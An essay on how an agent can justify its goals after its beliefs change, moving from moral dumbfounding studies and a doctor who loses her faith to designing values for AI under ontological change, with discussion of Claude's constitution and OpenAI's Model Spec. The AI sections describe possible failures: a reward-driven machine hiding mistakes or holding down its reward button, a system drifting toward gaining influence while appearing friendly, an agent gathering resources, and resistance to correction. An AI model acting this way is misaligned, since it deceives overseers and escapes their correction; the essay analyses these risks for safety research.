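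According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the researchers expected students to reason calmly about Heinz but to reject the other four cases without being able to explain why. The experimenter argued against whatever each student said. About Julie and Mark, he pointed out that the act had done no harm and that disgusting things aren't necessarily wrong. The share of students who thought that what the siblings did was all right rose from 20 to 32 per cent. Twenty-three students admitted at some point that they couldn't explain their view of that story, compared with two for Heinz and thirteen for refusing to sell their souls.

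Jonathan Haidt concluded that people feel a flash of revulsion, judge by it, and only then look for reasons. This conclusion became famous, but the evidence for it was thin. McHugh (2018) points out in *“It’s wrong but I can’t explain why!”* that the study behind it had a final sample of 30 and never went through peer review.

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) doubted that the students had run out of reasons. They asked 24 other students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable it was that the act would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them. The average rating was 20.

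They then interviewed 28 students much as the original experimenter had. Twenty-one disapproved of what Julie and Mark did, and none of them changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet when asked, all 21 said they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences. Most of those who had dropped their reasons explained that they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to assume the act was harmless.

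In a final study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to disapprove. Out of 53 students, 14 accepted that the act was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of them had nevertheless said that the act was not all right. In interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, another changed her principle, and a third explained that he had only meant that society disapproves, so only one of the 53 students was left dumbfounded.

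McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, replied that people can agree with a reason without having based their judgment on it. In their example, Pat turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. His friend then remembers that a surfing competition will have filled the beach, and Pat says "Yeah exactly!", even though the crowd wasn't why he said no.

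McHugh and colleagues put the story of Julie and Mark to 110 people, 20 of whom chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". When they excluded everyone who had agreed with a harm-based or norm-based reason, as Royzman and colleagues had done, 14 people remained and none was dumbfounded. But this rule also excluded 12 of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with the act. Those 12 had agreed with a principle that should have made them condemn it, so the principle can't have been guiding their judgement. McHugh and colleagues then excluded only people who had both agreed with a reason and mentioned it in their own words. This left 52 people, of whom 8 were dumbfounded.

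In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for dumbfounding outside the West. They gave four stories to 42 students in China and 181 Indians, and about half of each group chose the dumbfounded answer at least once. These figures may be too high, because anyone who claimed to have a reason had to type it on the next page, and a participant in a hurry could save time by claiming not to have one. In China, 8 of the 42 chose the dumbfounded answer even for Heinz, a story that isn't about a taboo. Dumbfounding is probably real, but less common than the first study suggested.

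The same researchers asked 253 people, mostly from the Middle East and North Africa, about a man who promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week and then doesn't. Only 22 said this was wrong but couldn't say why, while 159 saw nothing wrong with it. The doctor also made a promise to a dying woman, but she can at least point to a living girl who needs her school fees.

*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests why people struggle to give reasons for their taboos. Most people learn that incest is wrong without ever hearing anyone discuss it, because people usually respond to the topic by expressing disgust and changing the subject. They therefore get no practice in explaining why it is wrong. If this is right, the doctor should be most careful with the customs that nobody at home ever argued about. She has no old reasons for them, so any defence she gives is likely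 to be new.

She can draw two warnings from the dispute. She may have a good reason that she can't put into words under questioning, like many of Royzman's students. She may also give a reason that has as little to do with her goal as the crowded beach had to do with Pat's decision.

### Fitting judgements and principles together

The best-known procedure for justifying moral views is *reflective equilibrium*, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The doctor could follow it like this:

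1. She collects her *considered judgements*, the moral convictions she has when she is calm, well informed and has nothing to gain.
2. She looks for principles that would account for them.
3. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever she finds less convincing on reflection.
4. She repeats this until her principles and judgements agree.

Suppose she is sure that she should treat a child with malaria and that she shouldn't lie to the dying man. She tries the principle "Do whatever spares people the most suffering". It implies that she should treat the child, but also that she should tell the man a comforting lie. She could decide that the lie would be all right after all, or she could change the principle to "Spare people suffering, but don't deceive them to do it". If she changes the principle, she has to check the new one against other cases, such as giving an anxious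 patient a sugar pill.

One objection is that she may only be making her prejudices consistent. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that making a set of beliefs coherent doesn't make them credible unless some of them were credible to begin with. Take the man who had lost his belief in the ancestors but still forbade his daughter to marry an outsider. If he adopts the principle "A community should preserve its customs", it fits the ban, the graves and the offerings perfectly. He has then reached equilibrium without giving his daughter a reason she could accept.

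Norman Daniels answered this in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979), arguing that principles and judgements must also fit a person's background theories, such as theories of what people are like and what morality does in a society. These theories need some support apart from the judgements that the principles are meant to explain. So the father would have to say why customs matter so much. If he says that villages fall apart when people marry outsiders, his daughter can check the claim by visiting a village where such marriages happen.

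This makes prejudice harder to defend but not impossible. The father could fall back on the view that his people's customs are valuable in themselves, and no visit to another village would refute that. Arbital also suggests staying ready to abandon an explicit theory if it turns out to have serious problems that one hadn't noticed when adopting it. But that only helps someone who still has doubts, and Brandt was worried about a father who has none.

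### Does a false belief at the start discredit a goal?

Unlike most people, the doctor knows where many of her convictions came from. They came from a book that she now thinks is wrong about God, which could make them all seem suspect.

But people often reach true beliefs by unreliable methods, so a bad origin discredits a belief only if nothing else supports it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake that had seized its own tail. The dream wasn't evidence about benzene, but chemists later tested the structure by other means.

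Sharon Street used an argument from origins on a much larger scale in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Parents who cared about their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, so nearly everyone now thinks they have a reason to care for their children. If people had evolved from a very different kind of animal, they would presumably value different things. Charles Darwin imagined that if people grew up like hive bees, unmarried females would think it their sacred duty to kill their brothers.

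Street directed the argument at *moral realists*, who believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. If natural selection had nothing to do with these facts, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if it had led people to value the right things. A realist could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who perceived the facts correctly. Street thought this was poor science, because biologists can explain why parents care for children just by pointing out that such parents have more surviving descendants. Saying that caring for children is also objectively good adds nothing to the explanation.

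David Enoch replied in 2010 that the match needn't be a coincidence. If survival is at least somewhat good, then natural selection pushed people's values in roughly the right direction by making them value things that helped them survive. They didn't need to perceive any moral facts. But this reply assumes that survival is good, which is one of the beliefs Street had called into question.

Other philosophers, including William FitzPatrick, reply that people can reason their way beyond what evolution gave them. Mathematicians prove theorems about infinite sets, though evolution didn't equip anyone to do that. People have also come to care about strangers on other continents, which would have done little to help their ancestors survive. Street had anticipated this reply, arguing that people can only criticise some of their values by relying on other values, so if evolution has distorted all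 of them, reasoning will probably not correct the distortion.

Katia Vavova's reply seems to be the most useful one for the doctor. To show that evolution has led people away from the moral truth, one needs some idea of what that truth is. If people must set aside all their moral beliefs, they have no grounds left for thinking that evolution misled them. An argument from origins therefore works best against a few beliefs at a time, because a person can check those beliefs against the rest.

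That is the doctor's situation. Some of her convictions came from scripture but her dislike of suffering didn't, so she can use that dislike to examine those convictions. Street wouldn't object, either. She concluded that what matters to people depends on their own attitudes, not that nothing matters. The doctor can accept Street's conclusion and go on treating the sick. She would only have to stop claiming that suffering would be bad even if no creature had ever minded it.

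### The case against slavery

Opposition to slavery is a good test case because it drew on Christian theology. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa preached that nobody could buy a human being, since human beings were made in the likeness of God. Nine of the twelve men who founded the British committee for abolishing the slave trade in 1787 were Quakers. If there is no God, one of the central premises behind this opposition was false.

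But Christian theology also helped to defend slavery. Slaveholders cited Noah's curse on his grandson Canaan and Paul's instruction that slaves obey their masters. In 1845, Baptists in the American South formed their own convention after a dispute over whether slaveholders could serve as missionaries. Both sides believed in God and read the same Bible, so belief in God can't by itself explain why one side opposed slavery.

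The abolitionists also used arguments that an atheist can accept, because they don't depend on God's existence. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote one of the first protests against slavery in the American colonies. They quoted the rule that people should treat others as they would like to be treated, and asked their readers whether they would want to be slaves. A century later, Thomas Clarkson collected shackles, thumbscrews and the testimony of sailors to show Parliament the suffering that the slave trade involved.

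In *Twilight of the Idols* (1889), Friedrich Nietzsche argued that Christianity is a system, and that people who give up the faith also lose their right to its morality. On this view, the golden rule seems obvious to modern atheists only because they grew up among Christians. His argument has some merit, because people can mind their own slavery without opposing slavery in general. Some freed slaves in ancient Rome, for example, bought slaves of their own. But the argument is much weaker against the golden rule itself. A version of the rule appears in the *Analects* of Confucius, written centuries before Christianity, so people can reach it without believing in Christ.

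The doctor can therefore keep her opposition to slavery, but not every conviction she learned from scripture. She also learned there that suicide is always a sin. When she looks for other support for this belief, she finds good reasons to prevent most suicides, but none that applies to a man in agony with a week to live.

### Old goals as cases of a new one

So far she has examined her convictions one by one, but people often justify several at once by finding a broader value that includes them. In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes this as an agent learning to represent its old values as examples or special cases of a simpler value with a wider scope. He compares it to how physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

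Scientists who replace several theories with one have to balance simplicity against fitting the data. An agent that systematizes its values has to balance simplicity against what Ngo calls *conservatism*, which means keeping the values and goals it already has. His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. The theory gives clear answers where ordinary morality is vague, but it requires them to accept some conclusions most people find repugnant.

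The doctor's old religion was a system of this kind. "Do what God commands" covered nearly everything on her list, and it was simple as long as God was part of her worldview. Ngo points out that simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already uses to make predictions, which is why it seems bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. When she lost her faith, she went from one value back to several.

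"People's welfare" could again be a single justification for healing, honesty and giving, because patients are better off when she treats them, when they can trust her, and when their families have enough to eat. It would also give her a reason to do things that weren't on the list, such as campaigning for clean water.

But the same step can override the goals it justifies. Once honesty matters only as a way of promoting welfare, she has no reason to be honest when a lie would promote it better. Suppose she counts one point against a set of values for each separate value in it, and *k* points for each firm old judgement that it overturns. Keeping the three goals separate gets 3 points. Welfare alone gets 1 + 2*k*, because it overturns two judgements, that she mustn't lie to the dying man and that a tenth of her income is enough to give. So welfare alone does better if *k* is less than 1,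 and she should keep all three goals if *k* is more than 1. The procedure doesn't determine what *k* should be, and Ngo thinks that most people who adopt utilitarianism care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

Her conduct might not change for years. Ngo notes that a terminal goal can become an instrumental one without changing behaviour until an unusual case comes up. He worries mainly about this in AI systems. A system trained to be obedient and moral might systematize these values into doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting. A system that had learned to form emotional connections and to appear trustworthy might systematize these into gaining influence over people. Users would see the same friendly behaviour from both systems, at least for a while.

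An agent may also discard a goal simply because it doesn't fit the new system. If the agent brings all but one of its values under a single heading, Ngo expects the remaining one to look disproportionately complicated. For the doctor, that would be the Sabbath. She should be suspicious if her only argument against it is that it spoils an otherwise tidy theory.

### Three justifications for six goals

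Instead of appealing to welfare, she could say that she should follow rules that everyone affected could accept, an idea that T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Or she could follow Aristotle and ask what a person of good character would do. The table shows what would probably happen to her six goals under each option.

| Goal | People's welfare | Rules all could accept | Good character |
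|---|---|---|---|
| Heal the sick | Kept, and extended to preventing disease | Kept, within limits that leave her some life of her own | Kept, out of compassion |
| Tell patients the truth | Changed: she may tell a kind lie if it does more good | Kept, since patients could reject a rule that lets doctors deceive them | Kept, though she chooses her words with care |
| Keep the Sabbath | Changed: she rests whenever it makes her a better doctor | Changed: all the staff get a regular day off, on any day | Kept, as a weekly habit of rest and reflection |
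| Give away a tenth of her income | Changed: she gives whatever does the most good, probably more | Changed: she gives a fair share, which rises with income | Kept, as a habit of generosity |
| Convert her patients | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Reach heaven | Dropped | Dropped | Changed: she works on the faults she had hoped to lose there |

Healing survives under all three, so she doesn't have to settle a centuries-old dispute in moral philosophy before she goes to work in the morning. For honesty, rest and giving, the choice of justification makes a real difference. Four questions can help her tell whether a justification supports these goals or merely decorates them:

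1. Would the reason move someone who never had the goal?
2. Does it reject any of the old goals?
3. Does it give answers in new cases?
4. Would it survive the next change of belief?

### Moving a stranger

Suppose the atheist surgeon at her hospital has never given money away or taken a regular day off. If she tells him that a small donation would feed a hungry family, he may well give something, because he already cares whether people go hungry. But that reason won't persuade him to give exactly a tenth. If she tells him that tired surgeons make mistakes, he may start to take a day off, but he'll take it when the operating theatre is quiet. If her reason doesn't persuade him to adopt some part of her goal, that part is probably left over from her religion.

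Appeals to character work poorly here, because "A generous person gives a tenth" will move the surgeon only if he already admires people who give a tenth. She could explain what generosity is good for, but then she would be talking about the hungry family again. An appeal to rules works better with anyone who wants to be able to defend his conduct to others.

She has to choose a stranger who shares most of her other concerns, because no reason would move somebody who cared about nothing. The stranger must also be hard to fool, since a good salesman can persuade people with terrible reasons. The surgeon meets both conditions.

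### Saying no to an old goal

A justification that approves of everything she used to do looks as if she chose it for that purpose. None of the three candidates supports the goal of converting patients, but this does little to show that a candidate wasn't chosen this way, because she had already stopped believing that conversion saves anyone. The candidates can be tested only against the four goals she could still pursue.

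Welfare changes three of those four goals, rules change two, and good character changes none. That doesn't prove good character is the wrong justification, since all four goals may have been good. But she should try to think of something she used to do, and could still do, that a person of good character wouldn't. Perhaps she was proud of her tithe and looked down on nurses who gave less. If that is wrong by her idea of good character, then the idea has at least led her to a conclusion she didn't want.

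### Answers she didn't choose in advance

McHugh and colleagues proposed that a principle can explain a person's judgement only if the person also applies it in other situations. When they tested reasons about harm this way, few participants mentioned the reason, agreed with it and applied it consistently.

The doctor can test her candidate justifications on a case that her old list didn't cover. The hospital has one course of a drug and two patients who need it. The drug would raise a young mother's chance of survival from 40 to 60 per cent, and an old priest's from 10 to 50 per cent. If the mother could expect another 40 years of life and the priest another 10, the drug would give her an average of 0.2 × 40 = 8 more years and him 0.4 × 10 = 4. Welfare, measured in years of life, favours the mother. The priest might object to a rule that always puts the young first, so people looking for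 a rule that all could accept might settle on a lottery, or on treating the patient whose chance of survival would rise more. That leaves the doctor with a short list instead of one answer. Good character helps her least, because a kind and fair person would be as torn as she is.

A clear answer is not necessarily a correct one, and many people would find the sum about the priest chilling. But the test for rationalisation is whether the theory can give her an answer she didn't expect. She could write down its answer before asking herself what she would like to do. If the two agree every time, she is probably reading her own wishes into the theory.

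### The next change of belief

She can't know what she will discover next, but she can list the beliefs each justification depends on and check what would be left without each one. Doyle's program does a similar check when somebody withdraws a premise.

Justifying a goal by appeal to good character assumes that people have stable traits such as compassion, and some psychologists doubt this. In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 students at a theological seminary across the campus to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who thought they had plenty of time, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. Whether the talk was about the Good Samaritan made no significant difference. Gilbert Harman took such experiments as evidence that ordinary people may have no character traits of the usual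 kind. That goes too far, since how a person behaves on one afternoon is little evidence of how they behave over a lifetime. But the doctor would be wise not to rely on good character alone, because she might do more good by leaving home earlier so that she isn't rushed.

A justification based on rules that everyone could accept assumes that there are separate people who can accept or reject them. One based on welfare assumes that some lives go better than others, an assumption that is hard to imagine giving up, but it also requires a way of counting people. Both justifications would therefore run into Wei Dai's problem about minds that can be copied or merged.

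A good justification has to carry some risk of turning out to be wrong. She could avoid almost all of that risk by removing every factual belief from her reason. No discovery in physics or psychology would refute "It just feels right", for example. But that reason wouldn't persuade the surgeon, and she could use it to justify all her old goals and whatever answer she liked about the drug.

She can draw on more than one moral theory to justify her goals, but she should decide beforehand which takes priority when they conflict. Otherwise she could pick whichever justification suits each goal: character for her giving and the Sabbath, rules for her honesty, and welfare for her work on the ward. All four goals would then survive unchanged, and she would never have had to accept an unwelcome conclusion from any of the theories. If she uses rules to decide what to say to the dying man, she should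 also use them to decide whether the nurses get the day off that she has always kept for herself.

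## Writing values for artificial agents whose understanding will change

Engineers who write values for an artificial agent have to choose them before it has learned anything, whereas the doctor can choose a moral theory after she has changed her mind about God. The engineers also can't know which of their own concepts will later turn out to be confused.

Medicine has been through a change of this kind. In 1940 a doctor could tell whether a patient was alive by checking for breathing and a heartbeat. When a heart stopped, the brain died within minutes, so nobody had to decide whether being alive depended on the heart or the brain. In the 1950s surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart for an operation and restart it afterwards. Hospitals also began to use ventilators that could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard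 Medical School proposed counting such patients as dead.

Suppose engineers in 1940 had built a machine to run a hospital and wanted it to keep the patients alive. They could have written this goal in at least five ways. The table shows what the machine would do, years later, with a ventilated patient whose brain has permanently stopped working.

| What the engineers write | What the machine does with the patient |
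|---|---|
| A score for every outcome, in the concepts of 1940 | Keeps the ventilator on, because the heart is beating |
| A rule to maximise a reward signal | Does whatever earns the most reward |
| "Do what people would want if they knew more" | Predicts what the people of 1940 would have thought about ventilators |
| The goal, and an instruction to ask when a concept no longer fits | Keeps the ventilator on for now and asks a doctor |
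| The goal and the reasons for it | Works out which of the reasons still apply |

### Scoring everything in the old concepts

The simplest design lets the machine learn anything about the world but requires it to describe each outcome using only its original concepts, such as breathing and heartbeats, before scoring it. According to Wei Dai, people do something similar with their everyday picture of the world.

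This machine classifies a woman having open-heart surgery as dead from nine in the morning until noon, and then as alive again. If its goal is to maximize the total hours that patients spend alive, it will allow the surgery, because she loses three hours and gains ten years. If the engineers told it never to let a patient die, it will prevent the surgeon from operating.

The engineers could also make the machine use the old concepts for its predictions. In an online discussion of ontological crises, one participant pointed out that an agent like this never abandons its ontology. If its concepts are rich enough, it finds a way to describe new discoveries with them, much as astronomers once added circles to their earth-centered models to describe the paths of the planets. If they aren't rich enough, it grows increasingly confused. Its utility function still produces numbers in either case,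 but these may no longer have much to do with what the engineers wanted.

This kind of failure is hard to notice. The hospital machine would report that all its ventilated patients were alive, and would turn away a child with polio because no ventilator was left. The coin-collecting robot, by contrast, crashed when its concepts failed, so its owners at least knew something was wrong.

### Rewarding the machine

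A machine that only tries to maximise a reward signal doesn't need a concept of life. De Blanc gives the example of AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Suppose the nurses press a reward button whenever they approve of what the hospital machine has done. After reading the Harvard committee's report, they start pressing it when the machine switches off the ventilator of a patient whose brain has died. The nurses have revised their concept of life, and the machine follows them without having to translate its goal.

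But as de Blanc objected, the machine may learn to manipulate the signal. It could hide its mistakes from the nurses or find a way to hold the button down. Even if it did neither, the nurses could reward only what they understood. If the machine learned something about consciousness that no nurse could follow, the nurses would still use the button to enforce their own view.

People learn from rewards too, but they come to care about more than the rewards. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) suggests that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that people then value these situations for their own sake. Sotala finds some support in a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, the program represented two screens in similar ways if it predicted similar future rewards from them, even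 if they looked different.

Sotala would therefore have an AI system learn which concepts a person values and which kinds of reward gave rise to them. When something new came up, the system would estimate how rewarding the person would find it to live with, and so predict how much they would come to value it. Such a system might alter people's brains to make them easier to please, so Sotala would have it judge its plans by the person's existing values, which would normally rule out such tampering.

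### What people would want if they knew more

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more general way of predicting how people's values would develop. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* introduces it with a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is no orange juice, but there is lemonade. Anyone who thinks the friend would choose lemonade if they knew this can bring lemonade. *Extrapolated volition* is what a person would want after changes like this one, and Yudkowsky's version includes three kinds of change:

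- **Knowledge:** the person knows more facts, such as what is in the refrigerator.
- **Arguments:** the person has had time to consider more arguments. A man who wants revenge on the Capulets might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to a society.
- **Self-knowledge:** the person understands their own motives better and has somewhat more self-control. Someone who campaigns against green shoes might discover that the campaign came from bitterness towards the people who wear them.

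Engineers who used this design in 1940 wouldn't have to define "alive" for a hospital with ventilators, because the machine would predict what they would have said if they had known about ventilators. It also couldn't reach its goal by drugging them, because the goal is set by extrapolating the minds they had before any drug. Arbital compares moral judgement to counting. A pill that makes someone approve of murder doesn't make murder right, just as a pill that makes someone see seven apples on a table doesn't add an apple.

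The prediction depends heavily on how much of people's explicit moral theories the machine keeps, which Arbital left open. Suppose a devout doctor in 1940 believes that only God may end a life, but there is no God. If the machine keeps as much of her theory as it can, it may conclude that nobody may end a life and leave the ventilator on. If it goes back to her dislike of suffering and her wish for patients to recover, it may switch the ventilator off, because this patient can't suffer and won't recover.

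The machine could also be wrong about what her theory implied. In 1957 Pope Pius XII told a group of anaesthetists that they had no duty to keep a deeply unconscious patient on a ventilator when there was no hope of recovery. A machine given only her one-sentence theory would probably not have predicted that.

The order in which someone considers arguments can also matter. Sotala notes that when two moral intuitions conflict, the losing one may weaken, which can affect later decisions. Suppose a nurse has intuitions in favour of prolonging life (strength 6), respecting the patient's choice (5) and respecting the family's wishes (4). The stronger intuition wins each conflict, and the loser's strength halves. She considers one patient who refuses life-saving treatment and another who wants to recover at home although his family wants him in hospital. If she starts with the first patient, prolonging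 life wins and respect for the patient's choice falls to 2.5, so the family's wishes then prevail in the second case. If she starts with the second patient, his choice prevails over his family's wishes by 5 to 4.

If she considers the refusal first, prolonging life outweighs respect for the patient's choice by 6 to 5, and the weight she gives to respect for choice falls to 2.5. The family's wishes then outweigh it in the case of the man who wants to go home. If she considers that man's case first, his choice outweighs his family's wishes by 5 to 4. What she would want after considering both cases therefore depends on which she considers first, and the machine has to choose between the two answers.

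Bad arguments can change people's minds. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of rotating spiral patterns that could hack a human brain, and would exclude them using people's own standards for telling a valid argument from one that is merely persuasive. But those standards may also change as people learn more. The definition also requires the machine to know who counts as a person, so the machine would have to decide whether to consult the frozen brain.

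Users would have trouble checking any of this. A machine that understood far more than they did could tell them that they would have wanted something they now find horrible. It might be right, but a mistaken machine would tell them the same thing.

### Noticing that a concept has come apart

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for what happened to the concept of being alive. In one model of the world, or one set of circumstances, several features always go together, and a concept covers them all. In a better model or in new circumstances, they come apart. The machine of 1940 would have known only patients like the first two in this table:

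| Patient | Is the heart beating? | Could the brain still support consciousness? |
|---|---|---|
| A man reading in bed | Yes | Yes |
| A body in the mortuary | No | No |
| A woman having open-heart surgery | No | Yes |
| The patient on the ventilator | Yes | No |

Armstrong calls extending a concept to such cases *concept extrapolation*. One way to do it is for the machine to list several readings of "alive" that all fit its past cases, then watch for patients who count as alive on some readings but not on others. When it finds one, it can ask someone or choose an action that is acceptable on every reading. For the patient on the ventilator, this means leaving it running for another day while the doctors talk.

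Caution is harder to apply to the woman who needs surgery. The surgeon will kill her for three hours on one reading and save her life on the other. Not acting when in doubt is safe only where waiting is safe, and she may die on both readings if the machine does nothing until somebody answers.

Armstrong also considered what might happen if an agent's goal lost its meaning and nobody intervened. If the change scrambled the goal so badly that the agent could no longer affect its own score, he thought the agent would probably become inert. He worried most about a new goal that resembled the old one with a lot of random changes, because people would have trouble spotting the difference. Some readers thought he was too optimistic about the inert agent. They suggested that it might gather resources in case it found a way to raise its score, or that a lesser part of the program, such as its memory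 manager, might keep working and end up controlling the rest.

A machine that relies on asking people what they meant must first detect the ambiguity. It can compare readings of "alive" only if it has generated them, and the programmers in Arbital's example had not thought of frozen brains. The machine also mustn't ask too often. If it flags 2 per cent of 5,000 daily decisions, the staff get 100 questions a day and will soon stop reading them carefully.

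The people a machine asks may not know the answer, or may have interests of their own. The Harvard committee gave two reasons for a new definition of death. Patients who would never wake were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and the old definition could cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants. Those are reasons to want a new definition, but they don't show that the patients were dead. A machine that relies on people's judgement also takes on whatever influenced that judgement.

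### Writing down the reasons

A machine given its designers' reasons for a goal can sometimes work out how the goal applies to a new case without asking them. Sotala gives an example from American law, which traditionally held that a landowner also owned the space above the land, to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, this rule would have required airlines to get permission from every landowner beneath their routes. Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946.

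A record that said only "landowners prefer to own the air above their land" would not have helped the court reach that decision. Sotala argues that one needs to know why they wanted to own it, because then one can see that a plane at 30,000 feet takes almost nothing from them. The same reason can also support a landowner's claim, as it did in this case. Military planes had flown so low over a North Carolina farm that frightened chickens flew into the walls and died. The court decided that the farmer owned at least as much of the air as he could use along with his land, so the government owed him compensation.

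The engineers of 1940 could have written down three reasons for keeping patients alive: living patients can enjoy things and make plans, their families love them, and people need to be able to trust a hospital. The first no longer applies to the patient on the ventilator. The second still partly applies, because his daughter may want to sit with him before the end. The third is a reason not to let one tired doctor decide alone at night. So the machine could recommend switching off the ventilator after the family's visit, once two doctors have confirmed the diagnosis, which is more useful than only classifying the patient as alive or dead.

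Having several independent reasons for a goal also protects it. If each of three reasons has a one-in-five chance of failing when the machine's worldview changes, the chance that all three fail is one in 125. But if all three depend on the same assumption, such as that God exists, and fail only when it does, that chance is still one in five.

Engineers may still write down the wrong reasons for a goal, since they may be no better at explaining what they care about than the students who judged Julie and Mark. A machine that took their list literally would abandon the goal when the listed reasons failed, even though the engineers would have kept it. They could guard against this by telling the machine to treat the list as incomplete, but then the machine would have to guess what is missing.

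### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a document of this kind, *Claude's Constitution*. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write mainly for the model itself and try to explain what they ask of it. They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules don't anticipate every situation. Ideally, the model would understand its circumstances well enough to work out any rule they might have written.

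They give their longest explanation for "broad safety", which means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems. For now, they want the model to put this above its other ethical values. Their argument compares four cases:

| | The model accepts correction | The model resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Its values are good** | People lose very little | Things may go well, but only by luck |
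| **Its values are bad** | People can prevent a disaster | The result could be catastrophic |

Nobody can yet reliably tell which row a model is in, so accepting correction seems the better policy in both. Askell and Carlsmith also ask the model to value safety for its own sake, so that its safety doesn't depend on its agreeing with this argument. In Doyle's notation, the goal of accepting correction has two reasons, the argument and ({}, {}, accept correction), so it stays in even if the argument goes out.

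They take a different approach to ethics in general. They use words like "good" in their ordinary sense, whatever that turns out to refer to, which is close to a role-based definition. They then say what should guide the model under three different answers to what ethics is:

1. If there is a true, universal ethics that binds all rational agents whatever their psychology or culture, the model should be good by that standard.
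2. If there isn't, but humanity's moral traditions would grow towards some privileged consensus in ways that people endorsed, it should be good by the standards of that consensus.
3. If there is neither, it should follow the document's own ideals, such as honesty, avoiding harm and care for everyone affected, as people committed to those ideals would refine them.

This order protects the model from the problem the doctor had as a student, when her only theory of right and wrong depended on God. A model that stopped believing in universal moral truths would still have another standard to follow. But the order doesn't include a test for which of the three conditions holds. A model that wrongly believed it had discovered the universal ethics might think it was entitled to put honesty aside.

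As further safeguards against this, Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to keep a strong preference for conventional, expected behaviour, partly because it often knows little about the wider situation and someone may be deceiving it. If it must depart from what people want, it should choose the most cautious option, such as raising a concern or declining to continue. They also think it can act well without first settling the nature of ethics, just as a person can.

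A deeper disagreement is about whether universal ethics belongs at the top of the list. Suppose it turned out to require something that nearly everyone finds cruel. Askell and Carlsmith hope that the model would eventually follow it rather than an ideal that depends on human psychology or culture. Someone who shares Street's view that what matters depends on people's own attitudes would reject that ranking, though they would also say that the situation can't arise.

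The model may also have to revise its picture of itself. It may not remember past conversations, and many copies of it can run at once, so human ideas about death and continuity may apply to it only in a modified form, or not at all. Askell and Carlsmith encourage it to think about these matters afresh. If it finds evidence that its character doesn't match their description, they hope it won't conclude that its commitments were never real. They suggest that its commitment to ethics may be partly a choice, as well as a fact about how it already is. Similarly, a person who learns that her past kindness was mostly vanity can decide to be kind from now on.

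### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) announces a version organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to understand human values well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend and open to their oversight.

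OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as foundational. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it explains that its own goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

A model built this way depends less on its own view of ethics. If it came to doubt that anything is right or wrong, it could still follow people's instructions. But people state their intentions in an ontology too. A son who asks the hospital to keep his father alive may mean that he wants his father's heart to keep beating, or that he wants his father to wake up. The updated Model Spec has a new part on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. If the son has talked about taking his father fishing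 in the spring, the model can probably work out which he meant.

The two companies' approaches overlap more than this suggests. Askell and Carlsmith also ask the model to act on its best guess about what the people it answers to want now, not on conclusions they haven't yet reached, and to check with them if it is unsure. A model that followed this advice could bring lemonade when there was no orange juice, but it couldn't bring water on the grounds that its user would give up sugar after years of reflection.

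Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version of the spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples don't show what a model should do in a difficult case, because every consideration in them points to the same answer. This matters a great deal for an agent whose concepts may change. Every patient in 1940 fitted both readings of "alive", so no number of such examples would have shown which reading the engineers wanted.

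### Drift or conflict

The cases so far involve a machine that learns something new and then looks for a way to keep its goal. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the theory of minds and agency, argued in 2022 that learning itself creates a dilemma, because an agent that gains a lot of new understanding must either integrate it into its own thinking or leave it outside.

If an agent integrates a new worldview, the concepts it thinks in will change, and so will the outcomes it can imagine and the things it could want. Translating its old values into the new concepts leaves some choices open, so its values are likely to drift.

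If the agent doesn't take in the new understanding itself, something else has to use it. Benson-Tilsen thinks that understanding is of little use without a mind that can apply it to new situations, and that such a mind will have aims of its own. Suppose the hospital machine keeps its concepts from 1940 but runs a second program that understands the brain and recommends treatments for reasons the machine can't follow. The machine could check a few recommendations by working them out for itself, but this takes a lot of work, and the program may have made choices that no spot check would reveal. The machine has kept its values, but it has to rely on a program that may not share them.

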